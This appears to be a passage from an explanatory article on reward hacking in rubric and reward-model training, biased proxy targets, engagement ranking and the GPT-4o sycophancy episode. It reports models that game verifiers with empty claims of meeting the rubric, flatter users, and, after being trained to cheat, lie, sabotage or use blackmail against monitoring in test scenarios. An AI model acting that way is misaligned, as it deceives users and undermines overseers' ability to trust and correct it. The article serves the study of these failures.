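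The two results differ for understandable reasons. Choosing from 16 answers is a weak search, with a KL divergence of only 1.8 from the starting model. Reinforcement learning can go much further, and one of Stiennon's over-trained policies reached 250. The benchmark's answers are also fixed in advance, whereas training keeps producing new ones. Finally, accuracy records only which answer scored higher, so a reward model that always scored good answers 0.01 above bad ones would be 100% accurate but give training a very weak signal.

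Other studies have found the same weakness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues suspect that some developers had tuned their models to that benchmark, which would mean Goodhart's law applied to the benchmark too. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that benchmark scores tracked quality overall but that resistance to reward hacking mattered more. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores largely by making answers longer. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, length stayed much more stable and the trained model did better.

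*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the trained policy. It tests reward models on individual users' preferences and reports that its scores predict results after training much better than other benchmarks' scores do. This claim comes from the benchmark's own developers, but testing against individual preferences at least avoids treating a divided vote as a single standard.

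*R-Align* (2026) compared two language models used as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which performed about equally well on three reward-model benchmarks. The researchers then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions. The performance of the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the same tests.

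## Can a language model with a checklist replace the human judge?

A reward model reduces everything people liked about an answer to one number, and it is hard to tell which qualities raised it. A rubric lists its criteria separately, so anyone can read what earns points. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and a formula combines its marks into a score that can serve as the reward in training.

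### Three criteria for a sore neck

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, each with criteria written by doctors. In one conversation, someone whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone asks how to fix their posture. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces criteria for this conversation. The table shortens three of them and applies them to two invented answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer with posture advice only | Answer with posture advice and a warning |
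|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to relieve the strain and improve posture | +9 | Met | Met |
| Suggests less texting and more calls | +6 | Not met | Not met |
| Fails to advise getting professional help if numbness develops or other symptoms get worse | −5 | Met | Not met |

The third criterion describes a fault, so its weight is negative. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the marks like this:

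score = (Σ<sub>positive</sub> *w* × *g* + Σ<sub>negative</sub> |*w*| × (1 − *g*)) / Σ |*w*|

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, and *g* is 1 if the verifier marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. An answer earns points for each good thing it does and each fault it avoids, and its score is the fraction of the possible points it earned. The first answer scores (9 + 0 + 0) / 20 = 0.45, and the second scores (9 + 0 + 5) / 20 = 0.70. Adding a line about calling instead of texting would raise the second answer's score to 1.

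*OPD Before RL* subtracts the penalties instead and divides by the positive weights only, which gives (9 − 5) / 15 = 0.27 and 9 / 15 = 0.60. Both formulas rank the answers to any single question in the same order.

All three criteria reward including something in the answer, even the negative one, which penalizes leaving out a piece of advice. An answer that met the first two and included the warning would get full marks on these three criteria even if it also told the reader to twist their neck hard until it clicks.

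The model being trained usually writes a group of answers to the same question, often 16. GRPO, a common training method, then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

### Why the method spread in 2025

A language model can decide whether medical advice mentions numbness, even though no program can test the advice as it can test code. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes this as their main attraction. It adds that rubrics can help even in mathematics, because marking the final answer right or wrong doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

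Having experts write the criteria is expensive, as it was for FrontierCode. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a rubric from the question and a reference answer, labeling each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan and colleagues wanted every item to be objective and to cover a single aspect of quality, because wrongly giving credit often does more damage in training than wrongly withholding it. They also found that a language model wrote more objective checklists after seeing candidate answers, at least as judged by GPT-4o. In early experiments, though, their trained models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer.

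Later experiments with the same basic method have produced modest gains. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on HealthBench and raised its score from 42.8 to 47.4, but its score on a writing benchmark fell from 4.5 to 4.1. HealthBench also scores answers with a rubric, so the gain doesn't show that the answers got better in ways the criteria leave out.

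Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent check in *Rubric Armor*. They trained three small models with rubrics that a language model wrote directly from each question. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares whole answers, their models' length-corrected win rates rose by 1 to 3 percentage points. On Arena-Hard, a second test of this kind, one model gained about a point and the other two barely changed.

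### When the verifier gives credit wrongly

Mahmoud and his co-authors distinguished two ways a rubric score can rise without the answers getting better. The verifier can credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric can leave out something important.

To study the first, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. The two verifiers were GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and relatively weak, and GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and much more expensive to run. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but training never used its marks.

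Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the verifier had newly credited since the last check were rejected by all three panel members.

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak verifier on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again rose by about 25 points.

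These figures cover only new credits, so they don't mean that 65% of the final medical score was false. The false share of new credits can also rise partly because genuine improvements are running out. By the panel's marks, the medical model trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, still well above its starting point. On HealthBench it rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain, although the paper calls it a quarter. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

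The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

- **Partial credit (36.0%).** A criterion asks for several things and the answer supplies only some. The first neck criterion asks for both relief and better posture, so a verifier might accept posture advice alone. The verifier's instructions told it to reject such answers.
- **Reading between the lines (34.6%).** The verifier credits something the answer never states. For example, it might treat "listen to your body" as advice to see a doctor about numbness.
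- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The answer is on the right topic but doesn't make the required point.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. A language model sorted the mistakes, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Splitting compound criteria should reduce the first kind but would not affect the other two.

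The panel can be wrong as well. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel and both verifiers with roughly 3,200 marks by medical experts and as many by science experts, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal importance. Panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong verifier 80, and the weak verifier 76 in medicine and 74.5 in science. This test may understate how badly the weak verifier does during training, because the experts had marked answers from versions of GPT-4, which nobody had trained to score well with these verifiers.

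Because the panel is expensive, the researchers also looked for a cheaper way to tell when to stop training. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. It tracked the panel's score with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's in every run. With the weak verifier, the training score didn't show when to stop, because it kept rising almost to the end. The method would let a developer stop near the peak without a panel, but it measures only progress towards meeting the rubric.

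### When the rubric leaves something out

For the second problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the original model and from the medical model trained with the strong verifier. When the three panel models judged with the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7.

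| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

After training, the model's answers were nearly three times as long. A better verifier helped, since the overall decline was more than twice as large with the weak one. But the better verifier could not correct this problem, because it was applying the rubric properly.

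The proposed explanation is that rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics, and 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. An expert can list the facts an answer needs, but listing every way it can mislead is much harder. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest increase for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share of "avoid this" criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. This resembles the ten-paragraph article, where a search increased what the rule counted and made other qualities worse.

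Mahmoud and colleagues also followed individual questions through training. As the answers met more of the "include this" criteria, they became longer and contained more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false was not linked to the number of criteria met. The simplest explanation is that longer answers contain more false claims because they make more claims overall.

This evidence is correlational. The researchers ran each training setup only once, and they didn't test the explanation directly by training a model on rubrics that give more weight to avoiding errors. HealthBench provides a partial comparison, because its doctors gave 22.5% of the weight to things an answer should avoid. When the researchers compared the same two models on HealthBench's questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 in the earlier comparison. The explanation predicts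 a smaller fall, but the change in questions could also have caused it.

The judges without a rubric weren't neutral either. Their instructions were to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that training had produced. The study reports no comparison in which doctors or patients chose between the two models' answers. Rubric training also doesn't always have this result, since the models in *Rubric Armor* won slightly more AlpacaEval comparisons after training than before.

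### Biases planted in the judge

Wang, Hao and their co-authors planted the scoring mistakes themselves, whereas in Mahmoud's experiment nobody knew in advance which mistakes the verifier would make. They added 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen irrelevant feature, and recorded the score with and without this bonus. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. They tested each feature on two datasets, HealthBench and a set of instruction-following tasks.

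The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases, starting between step 68 and step 478. In the instruction tasks, it started at step 116 for the particular words, 301 for the format and 478 for self-praise. The researchers checked how often each feature had appeared in good and bad answers early in training. The more strongly a feature was associated with good answers, the sooner the model exploited it. Six cases are few, but it is plausible that the association explains the timing, because training strengthens whatever good answers happen to contain. If so, the biases a model exploits first will tend to be the hardest to notice, because they often appear in good answers.

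Planting a bias for self-praise did the most damage. The model trained on HealthBench with this bias scored 36.1 on that benchmark, compared with 42.8 before any training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Some of the other affected models lost little or nothing on Arena-Hard, possibly because its language-model judge also gave higher scores for the same features, so a developer who relied on that test could have missed the problem.

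The bonus was large and came from a single bias at a time, whereas a real judge probably has many smaller ones. *CogEvol* (2026), a company's report on generating teaching materials, describes an unplanned case. Part of the reward came from a model that judged how the pages looked, and training produced educational games that looked convincing but were unplayable. The developers added a program that opens each page and tests whether its controls work. The share of pages that human testers found unusable then fell from 25% to 10%. The samples were small and the company was reporting on its own product. Still, the remedy makes sense when a program can test the missing quality, which no program can do for the accuracy of medical advice.

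### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every training step. For example, if many rubrics include "well organised", a policy can earn that point each time by opening with a neat list. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. All answers to a question are still scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable.

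Randomly removing criteria makes it riskier for an answer to depend on just one. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 10 points, one because of a single criterion worth 10 and the other because of ten criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 5 points. But the first lead is always either 10 or 0, while the second usually falls between 3 and 7. Training gets a steadier signal from the answer that is better in many ways. Yang and his co-authors present this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

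GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the trained models' answers to other questions. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% on a hard part of HealthBench and averaged 28.2% late in training. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 31.5% and averaged 30.1% late in training. Dropout also raised the late average on science questions from 50.4% to 57.4%.

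Dropout helped mainly by slowing the decline. A developer who could stop at the peak would gain almost nothing from it in medicine and about two points in science. The science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Reweighting the criteria towards those that best separated the answers in a group also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

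Dropout works less well when criteria are near-duplicates. If two criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and doing so improved the results further. Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks, and the experiments don't show whether it helps when the verifier is already strong.

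### Rewriting rubrics under attack

*Rubric Armor* tries to find the missing criteria before training starts. A language model writes an answer that should satisfy the whole rubric but has a serious defect. The verifier checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge checks that the defect is real. Another model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer approves the new criteria. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

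In one example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric adds the missing check. This automates the repairs that the doctor made to the warfarin rule, with the advantage that the attacker looks for failures on purpose.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The original rubrics picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, and the revised ones 77.1%. The best competing method was right 74.0% of the time. When the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an answer, accuracy was 71.7%. The revised rubrics were hardly longer, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria.

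The revised rubrics also improved training results, but the gain varied widely between models. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, a 3-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 24.3% with the revised rubrics and 18.2% with the originals. For a newer 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 42.4% and 41.7%.

The same language model wrote the attacks, judged the defects and made the repairs, so a false medical claim that the model classifies as true could pass every stage. Yang, Zhang and their co-authors acknowledge that the judge's errors can end up in the rubric. Seven rounds of attack are also very few compared with the number of answers generated during training. A rubric that checks only whether an answer places Paris in Europe will miss a mistake about which river runs through the city.

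### Regrading claims of correctness

*OPD Before RL* describes a crude trick for scoring well on a rubric. The researchers had a large model write answers with access to the rubric, trained a smaller model to imitate them, and then trained the smaller model further on rubric scores. One science task asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The smaller model's answer included a statement that the derivation was present and at least 7,000 words long, along with the sentence "The response meets the rubric criteria." It received full marks. An answer from a differently trained model gave actual formulas and scored 0.648.

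By step 600, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers. The researchers then told the same verifier not to credit mere claims of correctness and had it mark those answers again. The model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

The second model learned by writing its own answers while the large model, which had the rubric, guided its choice of each next word. Only 1.7% of its answers contained the telltale phrases, and regrading lowered its score slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889. The researchers suggest that the first model picked up these phrases from the large model's answers, and that training then reinforced them because the verifier wrongly rewarded them.

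The verifier could evidently recognise the trick once somebody had pointed it out. But the researchers used the new instruction only to mark finished answers, not to train a model, so the result doesn't show how a model would behave if it were trained with that instruction from the start. In another run, where the large model had no instruction to maximise its score, training instead produced outlines that earned credit without the required content. For their final comparison, the researchers used a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, which had to quote supporting text before crediting any criterion about content. They also checked that the quotations were real. This should catch empty claims however they are worded, but a real quotation can still be false or irrelevant.

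### Updating the rubric during training

These tricks became common only after training had begun, so a rubric written beforehand was unlikely to mention them. Mahmoud and colleagues cite research that adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers. They suggest this as a next step but did not test it. It would let a rubric change in response to new answers, as Shankar's participants changed their criteria.

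A changing rubric makes progress harder to measure, because a higher score may come from better answers or from easier criteria. A language model or a person also has to notice each new fault. If a language model compares pairs of answers and favours long ones, the new criteria may reward length as well. People could compare the answers instead, but they would have to keep reading samples throughout training.

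## What harm have wrong scoring rules done in practice?

Most of the failures described so far happened in experiments, but scoring rules also help decide who gets extra medical care, which posts people see and how a chatbot talks to its users. Usually the harm comes from optimising the wrong thing. Training that rewards a model for cheating may also make it misbehave in situations that the rule never scored.

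### Medical need measured in dollars

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the organisations use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these software products. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their costs for the next, and treated that prediction as the measure of need.

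Using cost as a proxy for illness wasn't careless. Sicker patients cost more on average, and the programmes are partly meant to save money. Obermeyer also points out in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost figures appear in many data sets and need no cleaning.

But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations for the gap, including transport, working hours, discrimination and lower trust in doctors. The software did not use race as an input, but because it correctly predicted lower costs for Black patients, it gave many of them lower scores than it gave equally ill White patients.

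The researchers could see this because they had the software's inputs, scores and objective, along with the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They first compared the scores with actual costs and found that Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A developer who tested only how well the software predicted costs would have called it fair.

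The comparison with health gave a different result. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the proportion of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

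They also trained new predictors on the hospital's data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring patients when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The two predictors were much more alike by other measures. The top 3% of patients accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the cost predictor and 12.1% under the health predictor. Someone comparing overall accuracy might have treated the choice of target as a technical detail, even though switching from cost to health nearly doubled the share of Black patients among the highest-scoring. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because the costs themselves were biased.

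The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*. The study hadn't named the product, but PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified it as Optum's Impact Pro and reported that the company was working with the researchers on a correction. *Unabashed Bias* (2021), a law review article, records that two New York State departments wrote to the developer about the study on the day it appeared. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group, reports that a new target combining past spending with other measures removed 84% of the bias in the researchers' test. That figure doesn't show how many hospitals changed their software.

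Cost is probably not the only badly chosen target. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a later guide, describes software with the wrong target as far more common than software that has the right target but works badly for some groups. This judgement comes from the project's own experience, not a survey of the industry.

The evidence for the bias is very good, because outside researchers examined a product in live use and its manufacturer reproduced the result. The amount of harm is less certain. Obermeyer and colleagues measured who was selected, not how much sicker people became without the extra care. Doctors were also asked to consider everyone above the 55th percentile, so some patients whom the software underrated could still have got a place. The case for giving places to the sickest patients also rests on a common assumption among health systems that these patients benefit most.

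### What people engage with and what they say they want

A social media company can easily count what its users do, but it rarely asks them what they want to see. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a post for at least two minutes. This treats engagement as a sign that the user wants the post, but someone may also reply to a post because it made them furious.

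Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how far engagement and user satisfaction diverge in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also gathered the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. This second list controls for the choice of accounts, since people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

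Participants then judged all the tweets in random order. They rated the emotions in each tweet and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the writer was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about each side. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table shows some of the differences between Twitter's ranking and the newest-first list, in standard deviations.

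| What participants judged | Twitter's ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

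If the ratings followed bell curves, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from Twitter's ranking was angrier than a random one from the newest-first list about 63% of the time. A difference of 0.18 would correspond to 55%, so the effect on what people wanted was small. Users slightly preferred Twitter's selection overall, but they preferred the newest-first list when the tweets were political.

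Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking, so the ranking succeeded by the measure it was built to raise, much as the medical software predicted costs well. Finding the problem with political tweets required asking people separately what they wanted, because the company's figures would not have shown it.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by people's answers, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had judged. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's selection. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by people's answers was therefore also flawed, at least if social media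 should expose people to opposing views.

Many tweets tied because participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent. When the researchers broke ties against tweets hostile to the other side, instead of at random, people saw much less hostile content and no more from their own side. This small change required a judgement about hostility that came from neither the clicks nor the participants' stated wishes.

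The newest-first comparison is strong evidence because the researchers worked independently of the company and planned the analysis beforehand. But their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and people do not normally stop to answer questions about every tweet. The re-ranking was an exploratory analysis of about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already selected. The researchers only calculated the new ranking, and nobody used it.

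It is much less clear that engagement ranking does lasting harm. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, which found that ranking did not significantly affect how hostile people felt towards the other party. That experiment could not measure whether ranking changes what people write. If writers learn that anger brings them readers, posts will become angrier even in a newest-first feed.

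### A chatbot that learned to flatter

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's account is the main evidence for what went wrong in training, since outsiders could see the flattery but not the reward used to train the model.

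OpenAI wanted answers that were correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules for model behaviour, and popular with users. It trained the model on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal prefers an honest answer and users prefer a flattering one.

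| Answer | Main signal | User feedback | Total if feedback counts for 20% | Total if feedback counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Flattering | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Only the weights of the two signals differ between the columns. The flattering answer scores higher once feedback counts for more than a third of the total. A thumbs-down often identifies a real fault, so the new signal could be useful and still put the flattering answer ahead.

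OpenAI published two somewhat different explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and mentioned the thumbs buttons as a normal part of training. The second, longer account described an additional signal in this update and suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial did damage together. It also mentioned that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can sometimes make flattery worse. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and welcomed the second as much fuller.

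Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly reported flattery, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not test for it, although its researchers were studying related problems. The standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI chose to rely on these results over the testers' concerns and released the update.

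The user trial was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI says such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the update had just made that feedback part of the reward. The model therefore did well on a test of the same kind of approval it had been trained to win. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but the model had not been trained to improve them.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, but OpenAI does not say how many of them received the faulty version or were harmed by it.

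The company has since promised to test models for flattery before release, and to hold them back over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and might let volunteers try some models early.

The release, the warnings and the withdrawal are well documented, and OpenAI had little reason to invent an embarrassing decision. The evidence for its explanation of the cause is weaker. OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment and published no experiment in which it retrained the model without the new signal. The explanation is plausible, especially since independent tests have found that reward models often give higher scores to answers that agree with mistaken users, but it is unknown how much the feedback from the thumbs buttons contributed.

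### When training rewards cheating

In the health and Twitter cases, the systems did what their rules rewarded, and GPT-4o probably did too. Changing the target or returning to the old model could remove the problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated a less direct danger in a study published in November 2025. The researchers asked whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also starts to misbehave elsewhere.

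The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its reward, then trained it in real programming environments. They wanted working code but scored whether the code passed the checks. The model learned to cheat, as they had intended, but it also deceived people and attempted sabotage, although nobody had rewarded it for either. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

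One remedy, *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but it no longer disobeys anyone by doing so, much as a player who bluffs in a card game isn't committing fraud. Strict instructions not to cheat made sabotage and lying more likely, according to The Decoder. A plausible reason is that cheating still earned a reward, so the model learned to disobey as well as cheat.

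Anthropic was studying its own training methods, so replication by others matters. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) ran a similar experiment on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems to be incorrect, so honest work would not earn the reward. They gave the model hints, as Anthropic had. A control group trained on a version with the loopholes closed.

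They then looked for misbehaviour unrelated to programming. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to block a new system for monitoring it. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the law. A second language model also ran 101 conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The researchers averaged the results into a single score, with higher numbers for worse behaviour.

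Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in training runs where they never learned to. Across five runs, the cheating models ended with misbehaviour scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Models given the inoculating instructions also learned to cheat, but their scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to cheat.

The remedy does not always work. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues (2026), who also tried to reproduce Anthropic's result, found no measurable benefit from the remedy in the models they tested. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used arithmetic puzzles to test a version of it on two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both cheated almost every time while the instruction was present and almost never once the researchers removed it. This is encouraging, but the test did not measure whether the models misbehaved in other ways.

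Jose and Stastny's main experiment was a warning about how to judge such remedies. They wanted to protect a model in advance, so that nobody would need to control the instructions during later training. They first trained it on about 56,000 machine-written documents that described cheating as useful because it helps developers find and repair faults. The method succeeded on every test of the model's apparent beliefs. The model expressed this view when asked, defended it in debate and judged examples of its own cheating more favourably.

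After the programming training, these models scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than all the unprotected models. With four runs in one group and five in the other, a complete separation in this direction would happen by chance about once in 126 times. The documents had made the models somewhat worse on the monitoring scenario even before the programming training, but the difference remained when the researchers left that scenario out. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad behaviour instead of replacing it. Other documents, which linked cheating to particular ethical opinions, did produce models with those opinions, so the method seems better at creating an association than at overriding one.

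Evidence from outside Anthropic now supports the basic effect, while the explanation of GPT-4o's flattery lacks such independent support. But these researchers deliberately made cheating easy and gave the models hints, and the harm took place in invented scenarios. The experiments show that rewarding a model for cheating can change its behaviour more widely, but not how often this happens in ordinary commercial training. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents in a serious security incident in July 2026 seemed mainly concerned with how their evaluation was scored.

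## Does the scoring rule have to capture what people want?

The cheating experiments suggest that a scoring rule does not fully determine what a system learns from it. Some researchers think the rule must match what people want almost perfectly, while others think it is a mistake to aim for that. A more recent view is that language models have made a good match much easier.

### A purpose that nobody can interrupt

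The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early version of the view that a scoring rule must capture what people want. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described a bottle factory run for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the game's rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country.

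Wiener concluded that when a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people can't intervene before it has finished, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The factory owner could have stopped production on any day of those six months, but an off switch is not enough, because people also need to know when to use it.

A wrong purpose is therefore most dangerous when its effects are hard to notice or reverse. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, partly because users noticed the flattery. The hospital software's bias was much harder to notice because its scores predicted costs correctly.

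Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a stronger claim in his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Your mother is trapped in a burning building. The device can't process English, so you show it her photograph and set it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

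The doctor who kept repairing the warfarin rule had the same trouble, and Yudkowsky explains why the repairs never end. No human rescuer would consider blowing up the building, so it doesn't occur to you to forbid it. You also want your mother to be uninjured and not terrified, and you would accept the family dog's death to save her, but not a neighbour's. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He grants that a finite description could cover all such judgements, but he thinks it would be long and that nobody can predict which parts of it a particular wish will need.

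This conclusion applies only to a very powerful search. Yudkowsky makes an exception for genies that are not very powerful or intelligent, and a program that forecasts ice cream sales doesn't need a complete morality. The story also depends on telling the device to maximise a distance. If you asked only for a future where your mother is standing on the pavement, the device would probably produce an ordinary rescue, since that is the most likely way for her to get there.

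Researchers now call this problem *outer alignment*. In *Outer Alignment*, markovial, Pace and Dakara define it as specifying a reward function that captures human preferences, as distinct from *inner alignment*, the problem of getting a system to pursue a given objective. They write that conveying the full intention behind a request amounts to conveying all human values and ethics. This seems too strong for most requests. FrontierCode's maintainers, for example, wrote detailed criteria for programming tasks without settling unrelated ethical questions.

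### The rule as a chisel

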